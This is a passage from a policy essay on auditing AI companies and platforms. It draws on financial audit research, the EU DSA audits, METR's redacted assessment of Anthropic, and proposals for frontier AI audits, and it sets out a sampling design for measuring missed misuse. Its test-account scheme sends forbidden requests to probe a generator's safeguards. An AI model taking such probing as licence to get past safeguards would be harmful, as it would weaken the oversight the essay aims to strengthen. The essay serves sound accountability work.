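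Evidence that consulting had been corrupting audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and what they had paid their auditors for designing computer systems or doing internal audits, two services that the Act banned. Companies choose how much consulting to buy, so none of these studies is as convincing as a randomised experiment.

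There is stronger evidence for inspections. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which re-examines a selection of audits. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. Those who faced inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. That fits the Gujarat results. Under the old rules there, dishonest auditors could lose their licence, but nobody routinely repeated their pollution measurements.

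### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each platform chooses and pays the auditor for its yearly audit. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. They remove some obvious conflicts, but the auditor still has a reason to please the platform, which decides whether to hire it again.

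Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", a financial auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. They rate the platform's compliance with each of its duties as positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative.

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, and several big platforms received negative overall opinions. The auditors were therefore willing to criticise clients, but a platform can receive a negative overall opinion for a badly designed form as easily as for failing to stop serious abuse. The law also doesn't specify how many violations a platform may miss, so auditors had to develop their own benchmarks or start from those the platform used.

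Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned that traditional audit firms could reduce these audits to standardised exercises. Such an audit can check whether a platform followed its risk assessment procedure without examining what the assessment left out, and X's risk reports left out Grok. The audits are also slow. The first round covered the year to August 2024, so the public could wait more than a year to learn about a failure at the start of that period, while Grok's account posted millions of images in nine days.

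The DSA handles secrecy better. A platform can remove confidential material from the public version of its audit, but it has to send the full report, with its reasons for the removals, to the European Commission, which can fine the platform.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some AI companies voluntarily let outsiders evaluate them. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment didn't cover misuse, but it shows how much an outsider can learn from internal data and how much of that the public sees.

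METR's team held about 15 interviews and studied internal records on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

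METR could also compare the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

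The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it made the company sound more certain than it was. This mattered because the company had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold.

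METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible because METR was studying how the company improves its models. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

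Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk staff. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. But it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can therefore publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but may have to leave out some of the evidence for it.

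METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for fees. So far this doesn't seem to have made it timid. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because the company had relied on a weak survey. An evaluator that fears losing access might still soften a criticism without outsiders knowing.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities Anthropic seeks in an evaluator, and says that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which has been its partner since December 2025 in helping businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is much too large to depend on that work, but the partnership gives it a reason to want customers to trust Claude. An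 accounting firm with a similar partnership would face awkward questions about auditing its partner.

### Proposals for regular AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making outside audits a normal part of developing the most capable AI. Auditors would use a company's confidential records to check its safety and security claims. They would examine the whole organisation, including how it handles misuse, and update their conclusions when the company changed its products. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld.

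The proposal grades audits on four levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and level 2 gives auditors more confidential information so that they rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 impossible for now.

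They would forbid lead auditors to own shares in a company they audit, and require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They would also have audit firms avoid relying on any one client for a large part of their income. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet in AI. If an auditor worked only for five leading AI developers, at least one of them would provide 20% or more of the auditor's fees.

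Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments today. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and business customers as alternatives, but don't recommend a particular one. They call for progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate results about harms they might have to pay for, but not about harms that cost them nothing, such as a faked sexual image whose victim never sues.

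Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to look closely at any claim that only specialists can do the work, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Specialists are certainly scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI.

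Audits of this kind remain largely voluntary in the United States. Anthropic notes that AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Meta had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

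The main proposal in American states is to license private verifiers. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have done this and let AI developers choose and pay their verifiers. As in Gujarat, the threat of losing a licence would do little unless the state could test the verifiers' work itself. The state could also assign verifiers to developers, which would cost little and prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one.

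### How to audit a generator's misuse controls

None of these schemes directly measures whether a company is lenient toward misuse that earns it money. The following design, illustrated with invented figures, combines Gujarat's rules with methods for estimating errors.

#### Sampling what the company missed

Suppose a generator handles 10 million requests in three months, and the company's systems flag 50,000 of them as possible misuse. An auditor who looked only at the flagged requests could count the false positives but not the misuse the systems missed. The auditor therefore takes separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged requests.

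| Group | Requests | Sample | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 35,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,950,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 19,900 |

The company catches about 35,000 of 54,900 violations, or 64%. It also wrongly flags about 15,000 innocent requests. Because the estimate of missed violations is based on only 20 cases, the true catch rate could be from about 53% to 74%. The auditor could narrow this range by using another company's classifier to pick out suspicious requests and sampling more heavily from those.

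Random samples don't work for very rare abuse. If only ten of the 10 million requests came from people planning violence and the company had flagged none of them, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including one. The auditor would have to look for these cases in other ways, such as working backwards from crimes the police have investigated.

#### Labelling without knowing the customer

Two reviewers judge each request separately, without knowing whether the company flagged it or how much the customer pays. A third settles disagreements. The auditor publishes how often the first two disagreed, because a high rate would mean the rule is unclear. A different auditor relabels a random fifth of the cases, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

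The auditor then reveals the customers' sizes and checks what the company did about each confirmed violation. Suppose it acted on 80 of 100 violations by small customers but only 40 of 100 by large ones. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such as large customers' violations being less serious, so the auditor should compare cases of similar severity. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence that revenue affects enforcement than anything in the public misuse reports.

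#### Test accounts

A company could cheat by leaving embarrassing requests out of the records it gives the auditor. To make this risky, the auditor pays ordinary people to open test accounts in their own names and send a fixed mix of harmless and forbidden requests. If they send 500 requests and the company's records contain only 450 of them, the records are incomplete.

The testers' accounts also show whether the product's safeguards work for an ordinary customer. The company must not know who the testers are. They would need legal protection because they would be breaking the company's terms of use. Even then, they couldn't ask for sexual images of children, which are illegal to make in many countries even for a test. Only someone with specific legal authority could test the safeguards against such images.

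#### Protecting users' privacy

The auditor would read 11,000 of 10 million requests, or about one in 900. Reviewers could work on computers that don't let them copy anything out, and software could remove names before they read the requests. People often describe their own lives in enough detail to be recognised even without their names, so the company should tell users that an auditor may read a small random sample.

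If some business customers refused to let outsiders read their requests, the auditor's software could label those requests on the customers' own servers and send back only totals. This would be less accurate than human review but better than leaving these customers out, since a conflict of interest is most likely to matter with large accounts. If some customers still stay out, the auditor should publish their share of the AI company's revenue.

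#### Sharing the cost

If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 11,000 requests twice takes about 1,800 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs roughly $183,000 a quarter, or $730,000 a year. Engineers, test accounts and secure equipment might bring the total for a large company to $3 million.

Start-ups couldn't afford independent audits on their own, so the companies would pay into a pool in proportion to their sales. A levy of 0.1% on companies with combined revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million. That would cover five large audits at $3 million each and 20 small ones at $150,000 each, and leave $2 million for re-checks. A start-up with sales of $10 million would pay $10,000. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets the European Commission charge the largest platforms a similar levy to cover the cost of supervising them, but that levy doesn't pay for their audits.

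A public body would run the pool, set the fees and assign an auditor to each company at random. Each auditor would keep the job for about three years, because it needs time to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest similarly long assignments for financial auditors. Neither the company nor its auditor could end the assignment early without the public body's consent.

#### Publishing the results

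The company would get two weeks to correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would publish the company's objections with the report. The company could ask the public body to withhold personal information or details that would help people evade its safeguards, but it couldn't withhold the catch rate, the number of false positives or the comparison between large and small customers. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would barely apply here, because the share of scams a company misses wouldn't help a rival build a better model. A regulator would receive the full report.

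Some buyers would respond to the published figures. A bank choosing between two voice generators, for example, might prefer the one that catches more fraud. But most victims of misuse aren't customers. In Gujarat, the factories that cut pollution were mainly those that risked losing their electricity. Similarly, an AI company with a poor catch rate would probably need to face a substantial fine before it gave up profitable customers.
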